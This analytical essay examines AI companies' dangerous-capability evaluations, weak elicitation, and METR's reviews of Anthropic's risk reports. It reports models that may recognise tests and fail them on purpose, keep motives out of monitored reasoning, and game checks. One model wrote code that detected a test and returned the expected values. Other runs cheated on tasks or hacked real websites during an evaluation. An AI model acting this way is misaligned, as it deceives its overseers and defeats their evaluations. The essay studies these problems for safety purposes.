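OpenAI disclosed less about its tests of AI research ability. Its September card reported that Astra fixed 78 per cent of a set of real bugs from the company's own experiments. OpenAI wrote that this was below its indicative threshold for the High level but did not give the threshold in the text, so readers could not tell how close the model was. Two months later, OpenAI placed a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI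 Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) addresses another old complaint, that readers could not tell which tests a decision depended on. OpenAI now lists the tests it used to assess each threshold under separate headings from "additional informational assessments". Some of its newer biology tests are also less like quizzes. Turner (2026) describes two of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. One is based on 21 unpublished experimental results, and the model estimates whether each experiment will support a hypothesis. In the other, the model carries out simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. OpenAI and its partners call these tests exploratory.

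Once a developer stops claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability, its case for release depends on the safeguards, so outsiders need evidence about those instead. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found no clear jump in biological ability. The most important finding in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) was that an early version of the model, with the separate safety filters switched off, rarely refused dangerous requests in one test, although GPT-6 Astra had often done so. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every one.

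## Would better testing have found more?

AI Lab Watch also complained that weak elicitation had lowered many of the scores in the 2025 reports, which can make a model look much further from a danger threshold than it is.

AI Lab Watch lists the usual faults in testing: testers leave out an important tool, or the model gives up too early, puts its answer in the wrong format or gets too few attempts. Users can fix all of these. Anthropic's early 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 contains two examples. The company ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools, and in simulated network attacks the model tended to stop after extracting only part of the data. To its credit, Anthropic tested versions of the model without its usual safeguards, and it studied failures and rewrote its prompts to address them.

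Outsiders usually can't tell how much such faults lowered a score, because none of the reports that Reed and colleagues examined fully described its elicitation. Some companies have not even committed to attempting elicitation. METR's list of policies that address it does not include those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI or NVIDIA.

### Three scores that rose

AI Lab Watch supports its complaint with three comparisons, which it calls cherry-picked because there is too little public information for a systematic analysis. The comparisons can therefore show that large errors happen, but not how often.

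The largest rise was in hacking. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded from the low scores that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattacks or defence. The tests gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would make it crash or misbehave. The model had to answer in a fixed format without first writing out any reasoning.

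Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, Google's security research team, repeated two groups of these tests in June 2024. They let the models reason at length, run code, inspect the program as it ran and correct their mistakes. The table shows average scores, out of 1, on the tests of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error.

| Model and set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
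|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with tools | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's prompt | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, with tools | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

AI Lab Watch describes this as a rise from 5 to 100 per cent. The 5 per cent is the score of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand did not retest any of Meta's models, so their result undermines Meta's conclusion about language models in general more directly than any claim about Meta's models.

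GPT-4 Turbo did much better in one attempt with the tools and room to reason than in twenty attempts without them. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Better testing also lowered one score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 in twenty attempts on a group of tests about more advanced memory errors. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that an unintended flaw made some of the programs easy to crash. After they removed the flaw, the score fell to 0.55.

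AI Lab Watch accepts that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully help security researchers in their daily work. Their test programs always contained a bug, whereas much of the real work is finding the right place to look. Meta was therefore probably right about the danger in 2024, but its tests could not have shown it. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, an earlier post by the same author as AI Lab Watch, says that Meta's next edition acknowledged the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

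The other two comparisons use RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks that take human experts several hours. A score of 0 matches the poor but working solution the model starts with, and 1 matches an expert's solution. Anthropic ran a modified set of four tasks, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.24. AI Lab Watch reports that Anthropic got 0.21 from the previous model, informally known as Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from it on the same tasks. That difference of 0.30 between testers is ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

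Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. AI Lab Watch assumed that the real reason was worse elicitation. But *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* says its author had not investigated METR's way of reporting results, which seemed complicated. It also notes that Anthropic ran one task only four times, although the results varied a lot.

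Google DeepMind's score suggests that the method of calculation may explain much of the gap. AI Lab Watch reports that the company first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.15 on RE-Bench and later gave the same model about 0.72, almost five times as high. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, gives 0.73, recalculated using METR's methodology. According to a later account, Google DeepMind allowed 32 hours in total per task, split into either 43 short runs or 16 longer ones, and generally used the best run. Anthropic's 0.24 was an average, so if METR's 0.51 was also based on the best of several runs, part of the difference came from the scoring.

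The correction left the card hard to follow, because elsewhere in the same version Google still put Gemini at roughly 10 to 30 per cent of expert performance. Both figures could be accurate if this one describes typical runs and the other describes the best runs. But Google used the poor typical performance to argue that the model probably could not speed up AI research much, even though a researcher could run it many times and keep the best result.

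The higher score did not change Google DeepMind's conclusion either. The company later explained that it had set its alert threshold above human performance because AI systems should find such short, self-contained tasks especially easy. The argument is reasonable, but the company did not give the threshold, so readers could not see how close 0.73 was to it.

### How many attempts should count

A model with a 10 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent try has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A tester who measures only the average success rate will report 10 per cent.

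Anthropic once planned to allow a model ten attempts at a task. In the passage that AI Lab Watch quotes, the company said it would count the task as passed if the model succeeded at least once, because someone could probably raise a 10 per cent success rate much higher. But a model with a 10 per cent success rate would still fail all ten attempts 35 per cent of the time. Anthropic would have needed 29 attempts to catch it 95 per cent of the time.

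By the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts on most of its hacking challenges, but it used the average success rate for software engineering. It ran the model 20 times on 42 real programming problems. The model solved an average of 9.65, or 23 per cent, well below the 50 per cent threshold.

Two very different models could both average 23 per cent. One might solve the same 23 per cent of the problems every time and no others, so ten attempts would not help it. Another might have a 23 per cent chance on every problem, and it would solve about 93 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic already had 20 runs, so with almost no extra work it could have published the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

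The right measure depends on how someone would use the model. Counting the best of many attempts makes sense when trying again takes little effort and success is easy to recognise, as when a programmer can check whether code passes its tests. The success rate of a single attempt is more relevant when each failure wastes weeks of laboratory work, or when the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one. For one RE-Bench task, Google DeepMind used the average score instead of the best because the model could not see its score and so could not have picked its best run.

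AI Lab Watch's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* calls a single attempt the wrong measure for programming, but acknowledges that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed. Anthropic's threshold concerned whether a model could *reliably* do an entry-level engineer's work, which is a good reason to use the average across attempts. On the broader question of whether a model could speed up AI research, the critics have the better argument, because a company's engineers can discard failed attempts.

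Too few trials can also make a near miss look like a clear result. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model had to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, and the threshold was success in 20 per cent of trials. Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 4 out of 30, or 13 per cent, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20 per cent would succeed in 4 or fewer of 30 trials about a quarter of the time.

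### When a model recognises a test

More attempts help only if the failures are partly due to chance. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and this evaluation awareness can cause failures that aren't due to chance. The model might act more cautiously than it would in real use, or fail on purpose.

Suppose a model can do a task half the time, but recognises 90 per cent of a developer's tests and always fails those. It will then succeed in only 5 per cent of attempts. If it recognises a test from some feature of the design, it will fail that test every time, however often the developer repeats it. The developer would have to make the test more realistic or find other evidence of what the model can do.

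In 2025, Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for a related ability, situational awareness, which means working out relevant facts about its own setting and using them. The model solved 2 of 11 challenges and failed all 50 attempts at eight of the others. Google treated this as evidence that the model could not seriously undermine human control, which was fairly convincing for a model that often lost track of its situation. The same score from a much more capable model would be less convincing, since a model that understood the test's purpose might have a reason to fail it.

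Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty in early 2026 when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could undermine its evaluations. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that the company found it had elicited the model's abilities so poorly on one test that it had little confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test. The commentary recommends assuming that future models will be able to undermine evaluations, and distrusting failures on such tests because a model has an incentive to fail. Anthropic could not use its result to rule out the ability, but none of this shows that Opus 4.6 recognised the test or held back.

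A model's attention to tests can also raise its score. When Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to speed up a training program, the model made it seven times faster, broke it with further changes, and then wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected values. Testers therefore have to look for undeserved successes as well as avoidable failures. Google's checks on its hacking tests were better suited to finding undeserved successes than missing tools or formatting problems, which would mostly show up in failed attempts. For each set of attempts, its staff examined at least one success if there was one, and otherwise a failure.

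### How much elicitation is enough

Developers can reply that tests should measure what real attackers could do, and that most attackers have much less skill and money than a specialist team. Anthropic made a version of this argument about Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model passed two of the three cyber ranges with the help of Incalmo, research software that handled the low-level details of an attack. Anthropic did not consider this a sign of immediate harm, because Incalmo did not yet work outside those simulations.

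That was a fair point in early 2025, but it depended on nobody building a more general tool. Once someone publishes such a tool, people can use it without the skill it took to build. A developer should test with the best tools attackers are likely to have at any time while the model is available, which could be years if someone steals it.

The argument about unskilled attackers does not apply to AI research, where the likely users are the developer's own staff. They have more expertise and computing power than almost anyone outside the company, and strong reasons to get the most out of the model. Two of AI Lab Watch's three comparisons concern AI research.

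Another objection, from a commenter on AI Lab Watch's post, is that poor elicitation matters less because current tests require too little long-term memory and learning to reveal much about real usefulness. This is a good reason to doubt that a high score shows danger, but a low score is reassuring only if the testers made a proper effort to elicit the model's abilities.

A more serious problem is that no developer has the resources to run something like OpenAI's 41-hour browser test of Astra for every ability and every unfinished version. Publishing good elicitation methods can also make models more useful to everyone, including attackers. In the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one participant argues that testers either miss capabilities and create false confidence, or end up doing "public competitive elicitation & amplification work". Developers can mostly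 avoid this dilemma by keeping their best techniques private and publishing the scores. This is harder for outside testers who want others to be able to check their work.

An easier option is to leave a safety margin by acting when a model scores well below the dangerous level. Google sets its alert thresholds "significantly below" its danger levels, so that if a model stays under the alert threshold, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next round of tests will be dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

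The margin between the alert threshold and the danger level already has to cover progress between tests, so weak elicitation can use it up. Suppose the danger level is 60 points and the alert is at 40. A model that scores 39 appears to be 21 points from the danger level, but if poor elicitation has hidden 15 points, the real distance is 6. The next model could cross the danger level before anyone tests it.

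Anthropic's early policy appears to have defined its margin differently. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a tentative reading that the warning level was at least six times lower in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. A margin like this has a definite size, but it doesn't directly show how much a finished model could gain from better prompts and tools.

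AI Lab Watch's comparisons suggest roughly how large the margin might have to be. The higher score was about 2.4 times the lower one for Anthropic, 5 times for Google DeepMind and 20 times for Meta's test. To cover a factor of 20, a developer would have to treat a score of 5 per cent as a possible 100 per cent, and almost every model would set off the alert. A margin therefore cannot replace basic steps such as letting a model reason and use standard tools, though it might cover the difference between competent and excellent elicitation.

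A developer could estimate that difference by giving a specialist team a few months with an older model and measuring how much the model's score rose, but the result might not apply to a newer model. In Glazunov and Brand's tests, the same tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt by 0.69 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's by only 0.01, partly because smaller models struggled to use them. A margin based on Flash would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo.

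Elicitation matters less once a developer assumes that its model is dangerous and adds safeguards. By August 2025, four companies had said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. But elicitation still matters wherever a company relies on a low score. For example, OpenAI's claim that Astra is below the Critical level in biology rests partly on the model's low score for predicting the effects of mutations. Better elicitation would have to raise that score by only half to reach the threshold.

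## What did METR find when it examined Anthropic's own case?

AI Lab Watch and the other critics of the companies' test results mostly saw only published reports, so a developer could reply that its full evidence was stronger. METR has been able to check this at Anthropic, because the company showed it internal documents and answered its questions for three risk assessments between August 2025 and April 2026. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but in its review of the February 2026 Risk Report it found that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to establish this.

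### How METR rates an argument

METR breaks an assessment into its main claims and rates each claim in three ways. Adequacy of information is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic was realistic about how strong that support was. Agreement is METR's own opinion of the claim, which can draw on any evidence, including METR's own tests. METR can therefore agree with a claim but rate the argument for it poorly.

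METR also grades the problems it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue casts meaningful doubt on a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a critical issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. None of the three reviews lists a critical issue.

### Whether Claude Opus 4 could hide its reasoning

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) covers Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly weaken safety research or poison its successors' training data. The assessment was a trial run, and Anthropic (2025) explained that its policy did not yet depend on it because Opus 4 had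 not reached the relevant threshold for AI research.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks and probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed mainly with the claim about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning as they work, and Anthropic monitors this text for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 could work out how to hide a deceptive motive without writing down any of that reasoning.

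METR replied that keeping quiet about a motive might not take any planning. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to stop mentioning it but continue to cheat. It could also learn to recognise tests without writing that it recognises them. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, but became slightly less confident in Anthropic's conclusion.

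This made it important to know how much pressure Anthropic's training had put on the written reasoning. METR had sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who read only the published version could not have found this mistake.

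METR also made a milder version of AI Lab Watch's complaint that companies don't say what would change their minds. It wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. Even with access to internal documents, METR had evidently not found a clear rule that outsiders had missed.

### Whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised its tests

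By March 2026, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic looked for signs that the model had dangerous goals. Much of this assessment used artificial scenarios, which the model might recognise as tests (evaluation awareness). Anthropic argued that generating new scenarios for each run had reduced this problem, but METR expected the model to recognise that these were artificial too. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model noticed a test and whether noticing changed its behaviour.

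METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In its own measurements on software tasks, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than sabotage, but an assessment that misses small problems might miss larger ones. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

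Another of METR's major objections was that Anthropic provided very little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could *not* do. The company relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR doubted would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR recommended a more rigorous way of ruling them out and believed it was still possible to create tests that put an upper limit on what current models could do. Anthropic used the same survey in its Risk Report, where much more depended on it.

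### A rule-out that rested on 16 people

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under its rewritten policy. In the section on automated research and development, Anthropic feared that AI could speed up technical progress so much that one country or group gained overwhelming power, or that AI systems with dangerous goals would use new technology against people. It rated the current risk of either as "very low" because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields and used the work of an entry-level researcher at the company as its point of comparison.

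The evidence was as follows.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public test | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| Internal tests of improving machine-learning code | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| Internal tests based on Anthropic's own research | 0.613, above the rule-out limit of 0.6 |
| Survey of technical staff | 0 of 16 thought the model met the threshold |
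| Pace of improvement between models | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

Anthropic had set a threshold of 0.6 on tests based on its own research. If a model scored below that, Anthropic could rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored slightly above the threshold, so Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule this out, though the score did not prove that the model was as good as a researcher. The company deserves credit for publishing both the threshold and the result, but it then based its conclusion mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

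In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. Staff said that the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. These comments are useful evidence about the model's weaknesses, but the figure of 0 out of 16 is much less useful, for reasons METR explained in May in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

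### What the answers could not show

The lowest answer available to staff was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, they would all choose that answer, and Anthropic would report that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The result would be the same if they all put the chance at 1 per cent, though only the 1 per cent estimate could support a rating of "very low". METR rated this as a significant issue and suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent or letting people write in any percentage.

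The result also became unanimous only after Anthropic contacted five of the 16 participants, who had originally given more worrying answers. METR noted in its March review that three of them had said a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic concluded that the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

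People may be more reluctant to give a worrying answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It rated this as a minor issue. Even fair conversations could have biased the result, because Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk. Suppose four people had misread the question, two making the model look too capable and two making it look too weak. Anthropic would have found and corrected only the first two mistakes.

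One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not answer directly. The survey had also asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Anthropic left the word "modest" out of its report, so readers could have concluded that staff had ruled out more than they were asked about.

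METR also thought the survey's framing might encourage staff to understate what the model could do. The title referred to ASL-4, the level of protection above ASL-3, and the introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached that level for AI research. The most important question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR didn't object to telling people what a survey was for, but it recommended more neutral wording.

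Staff may also have been wrong. METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, which had made it sceptical of survey answers about AI's effects on people's own work. It especially doubted that people could judge the most a new model might achieve with better tools. Anthropic's participants had to judge this for a model they had not used for long, and some of their experience was with unfinished versions.

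METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. If 10 per cent of all technical staff had thought that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them 19 per cent of the time (0.9^16). A larger survey would have measured staff opinion more precisely, but it would not have helped if most of the staff underestimated the model for the same reason.

### Speeding up research without replacing researchers

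The survey's question was too narrow, however well the survey was run. METR pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up research long before it could do all of a researcher's work. In its example, AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people still decide the research direction. Such a system would fail Anthropic's test of full automation, yet it could cause the rapid progress that Anthropic feared.

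Suppose researchers spend 80 per cent of their time carrying out experiments and 20 per cent deciding what to try. If AI did the first part almost instantly, the work would go five times as fast (1 / 0.2), even though AI could not entirely replace any researcher. To double the speed, AI would need to take over only half the work. Real gains would be smaller because experiments also need computing time, but research could still speed up a lot without full automation.

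Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry covered this possibility, since they applied to AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Survey participants estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent, or a doubling. That doesn't mean the company's research was moving twice as fast, but it was a reason to look more closely at acceleration, for which Anthropic had only a rough measurement that it did not trust much.

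METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for other fields. It thought Anthropic was probably right that automation would become risky in AI research first. But Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research in *any* field as very low, and had not compared AI's progress in AI research with its progress in fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

### A true conclusion and an adequate case

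METR's ratings of the main claims come from the updated version of the review, which assumes that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey.

| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
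| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted Anthropic's starting point and its conclusion but was not sure that the first justified the second. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the original report had been its only evidence. It agreed because it had run its own tests of the model and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

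Anthropic could reasonably reply that the weak case did no harm, since the conclusion was right. Anthropic also had better evidence than it had published. It privately told METR how staff were using the model, how the model scored on an index of general capabilities and what mistakes it made. METR considered this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, so the published case was weak partly because of what Anthropic chose to leave out. But METR still needed outside evidence to conclude that the risk was *very* low, so better disclosure would only have fixed part of the problem.

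Much of that outside evidence also came too late to support the original decision. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it could not have known that the model would be in public use for the next few months without automating a field of research. A developer that releases a model on weak evidence and turns out to be right was partly lucky. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had a considerably more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the Risk Report nor the review covered.

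In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model and that it planned to use only inside the company. Because the public can't use such a model, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own case or on a reviewer with access for evidence of what it can do.

A weak method can also give correct answers for a long time before it fails. Suppose a company surveys its staff about five models in a row, and the models' true chances of being able to replace a junior researcher within three months are 1, 5, 15, 30 and 45 per cent. Even if every participant knew the exact figures, they would all answer "unlikely" all five times. The company could cite the first four correct answers as a reason to trust the fifth, although the survey could not show that the risk was growing.

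The absence of known incidents is similarly limited as evidence, because someone has to notice an incident for it to be known. In March, METR relied partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that not finding any would be more convincing. That advice looks better in hindsight, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company's models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

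In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also revised another of its February conclusions, changing its rating in this area from "very low" to "low". METR had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so this does not count against its work. It does show that an assessment can miss a fact about the company's own safeguards even when the company reasons carefully from the facts it has.

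Someone who saw only METR's ratings could easily overestimate how much Anthropic's published argument had established, because METR calls an issue critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. A very poor argument could therefore have no critical issues if METR believed the conclusion for other reasons. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

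### The terms of the reviews

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review before publication. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the two reviews in the first half of 2026, but did not. It redacted nothing from the review of the February Risk Report, and in the March review METR only reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6.

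Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, because a nonprofit that wants access to the next model has a reason not to offend the company. Nothing in the reviews suggests that this happened, and METR did call Anthropic's evidence "inadequate". METR could say publicly that it was conducting the review, so people could have noticed if the result never appeared. It wanted future agreements to let the company redact confidential information but not block a whole review.

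In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic still had a veto, and it again made no redactions. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

In 2025 METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into its newer models. METR also wanted to interview employees to check the company's answers to its list of assumptions, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

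Anthropic also revised its reports in response to METR's reviews. An earlier draft of METR's first review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points. In March, the company's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. Such improvements are a good reason to have reviewers, but they make a developer's first attempt look better than it was. For both 2026 reviews, METR published one version about the original report and another about the expected revision, and advised people to read the original.

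### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. The company raised its rating for automated research from "very low" to "low". According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic said its models did not meet the threshold for further safeguards, but that it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems.

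Anthropic acted on several of METR's concerns, although METR was not always clearly the reason. In March, METR recommended monitoring much more than the 10 per cent of internal coding sessions that Anthropic then covered. By August, one of the company's automated monitors checked all the written reasoning and answers from the most common coding tools for most internal users, while another checked a quarter of the sessions in which the model might take an important action. A METR employee had also looked for ways around the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

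The evidence about research ability had improved too. Mowshowitz describes a new test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the underlying causes of problems from Anthropic's past work that people had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably handle. The company estimated that a model able to replace its research staff completely would score about 85 per cent. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 and Model 2 scored 62.8. The 85 per cent figure is a judgement, and another company might choose a different one, but readers can see how far below it the models are, which they could not do with a survey whose lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent.

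Staff opinion had also changed since the February survey. By August, according to Mowshowitz, many engineers were saying that a model might fully replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic also assessed other fields, as METR had wanted, though sometimes with very little evidence. It based its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10 per cent on one interview.

The August report also addressed acceleration. Anthropic treated the doubling of pace in its current threshold as an early warning of a much more extreme scenario, in which AI improves AI so quickly that one year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing power. The company publicly acknowledged that AI was already speeding up its research considerably, but did not think the pace had doubled.

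The private version expressed less certainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

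The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate covered all causes of the acceleration, and METR attributed more than half of the increase to AI, so the estimate does not directly measure Anthropic's threshold. But it shows how uncertain such figures are. Anthropic publicly stated which side of the threshold its best estimate fell on, but not how easily the true figure could be on the other side.

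METR published its conclusions in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but without most of the evidence behind them, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. In a separate review published the same day, METR questioned whether the July models had stayed below the threshold. Later that month, Anthropic announced, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold.

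## Would a stricter burden of proof make the policies unworkable or empty?

Holden Karnofsky (2026) makes the most detailed case against holding AI developers to a stricter burden of proof in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He helped METR develop the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He writes in a personal capacity, but he is defending his own work, since he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that took effect as version 3 on 24 February 2026.

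He has five main objections to strict commitments. Safeguards that a company cannot achieve give its staff no useful target. If crossing a threshold would seriously burden the company, staff face pressure to conclude that a model is still below it. People who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its letter but neglect its purpose. Burdensome rules that achieve little turn people against AI safety in general. And a company that pauses alone may simply let less careful rivals overtake it.

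Most of these objections concern what a company must do when it cannot show that a model is safe, whereas AI Lab Watch and METR mainly asked for better evidence. A policy could require a company to run more convincing tests, explain in advance how it will interpret them, and publish the results, without requiring a pause if the results are bad.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky once expected dangerous-capability evaluations to reveal a fairly clear line. A company would see a model cross it early enough to prevent serious harm, and the evidence would be strong enough to support a campaign for government action. He now thinks this was a mistake, because a company may become unable to argue convincingly that the risk is low long before it can convince most people that the risk is high. He calls this gap the grey zone.

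Karnofsky's example is chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It then looked for better evidence, partly through a well-resourced randomised trial. More than nine months later, he wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

An invented example shows how a company can get stuck like this. Suppose it will call a model safe only if the evidence puts the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack using the model below 0.1 per cent, and governments will take drastic action only if the evidence puts it above 5 per cent.

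| Evidence so far | Estimated chance per year | Meets the bar for "safe"? | Meets the bar for "alarming"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests | 0.02% to 4% | No | No |
| Quick tests and a long trial | 0.5% to 2% | No | No |

The company is in the grey zone in both rows, but for different reasons. It does not know whether the model is safe after running only the quick tests. After the trial, it knows that the model is not safe by its own standard, but the danger is still too small to alarm governments, and more testing cannot close the gap between the two bars.

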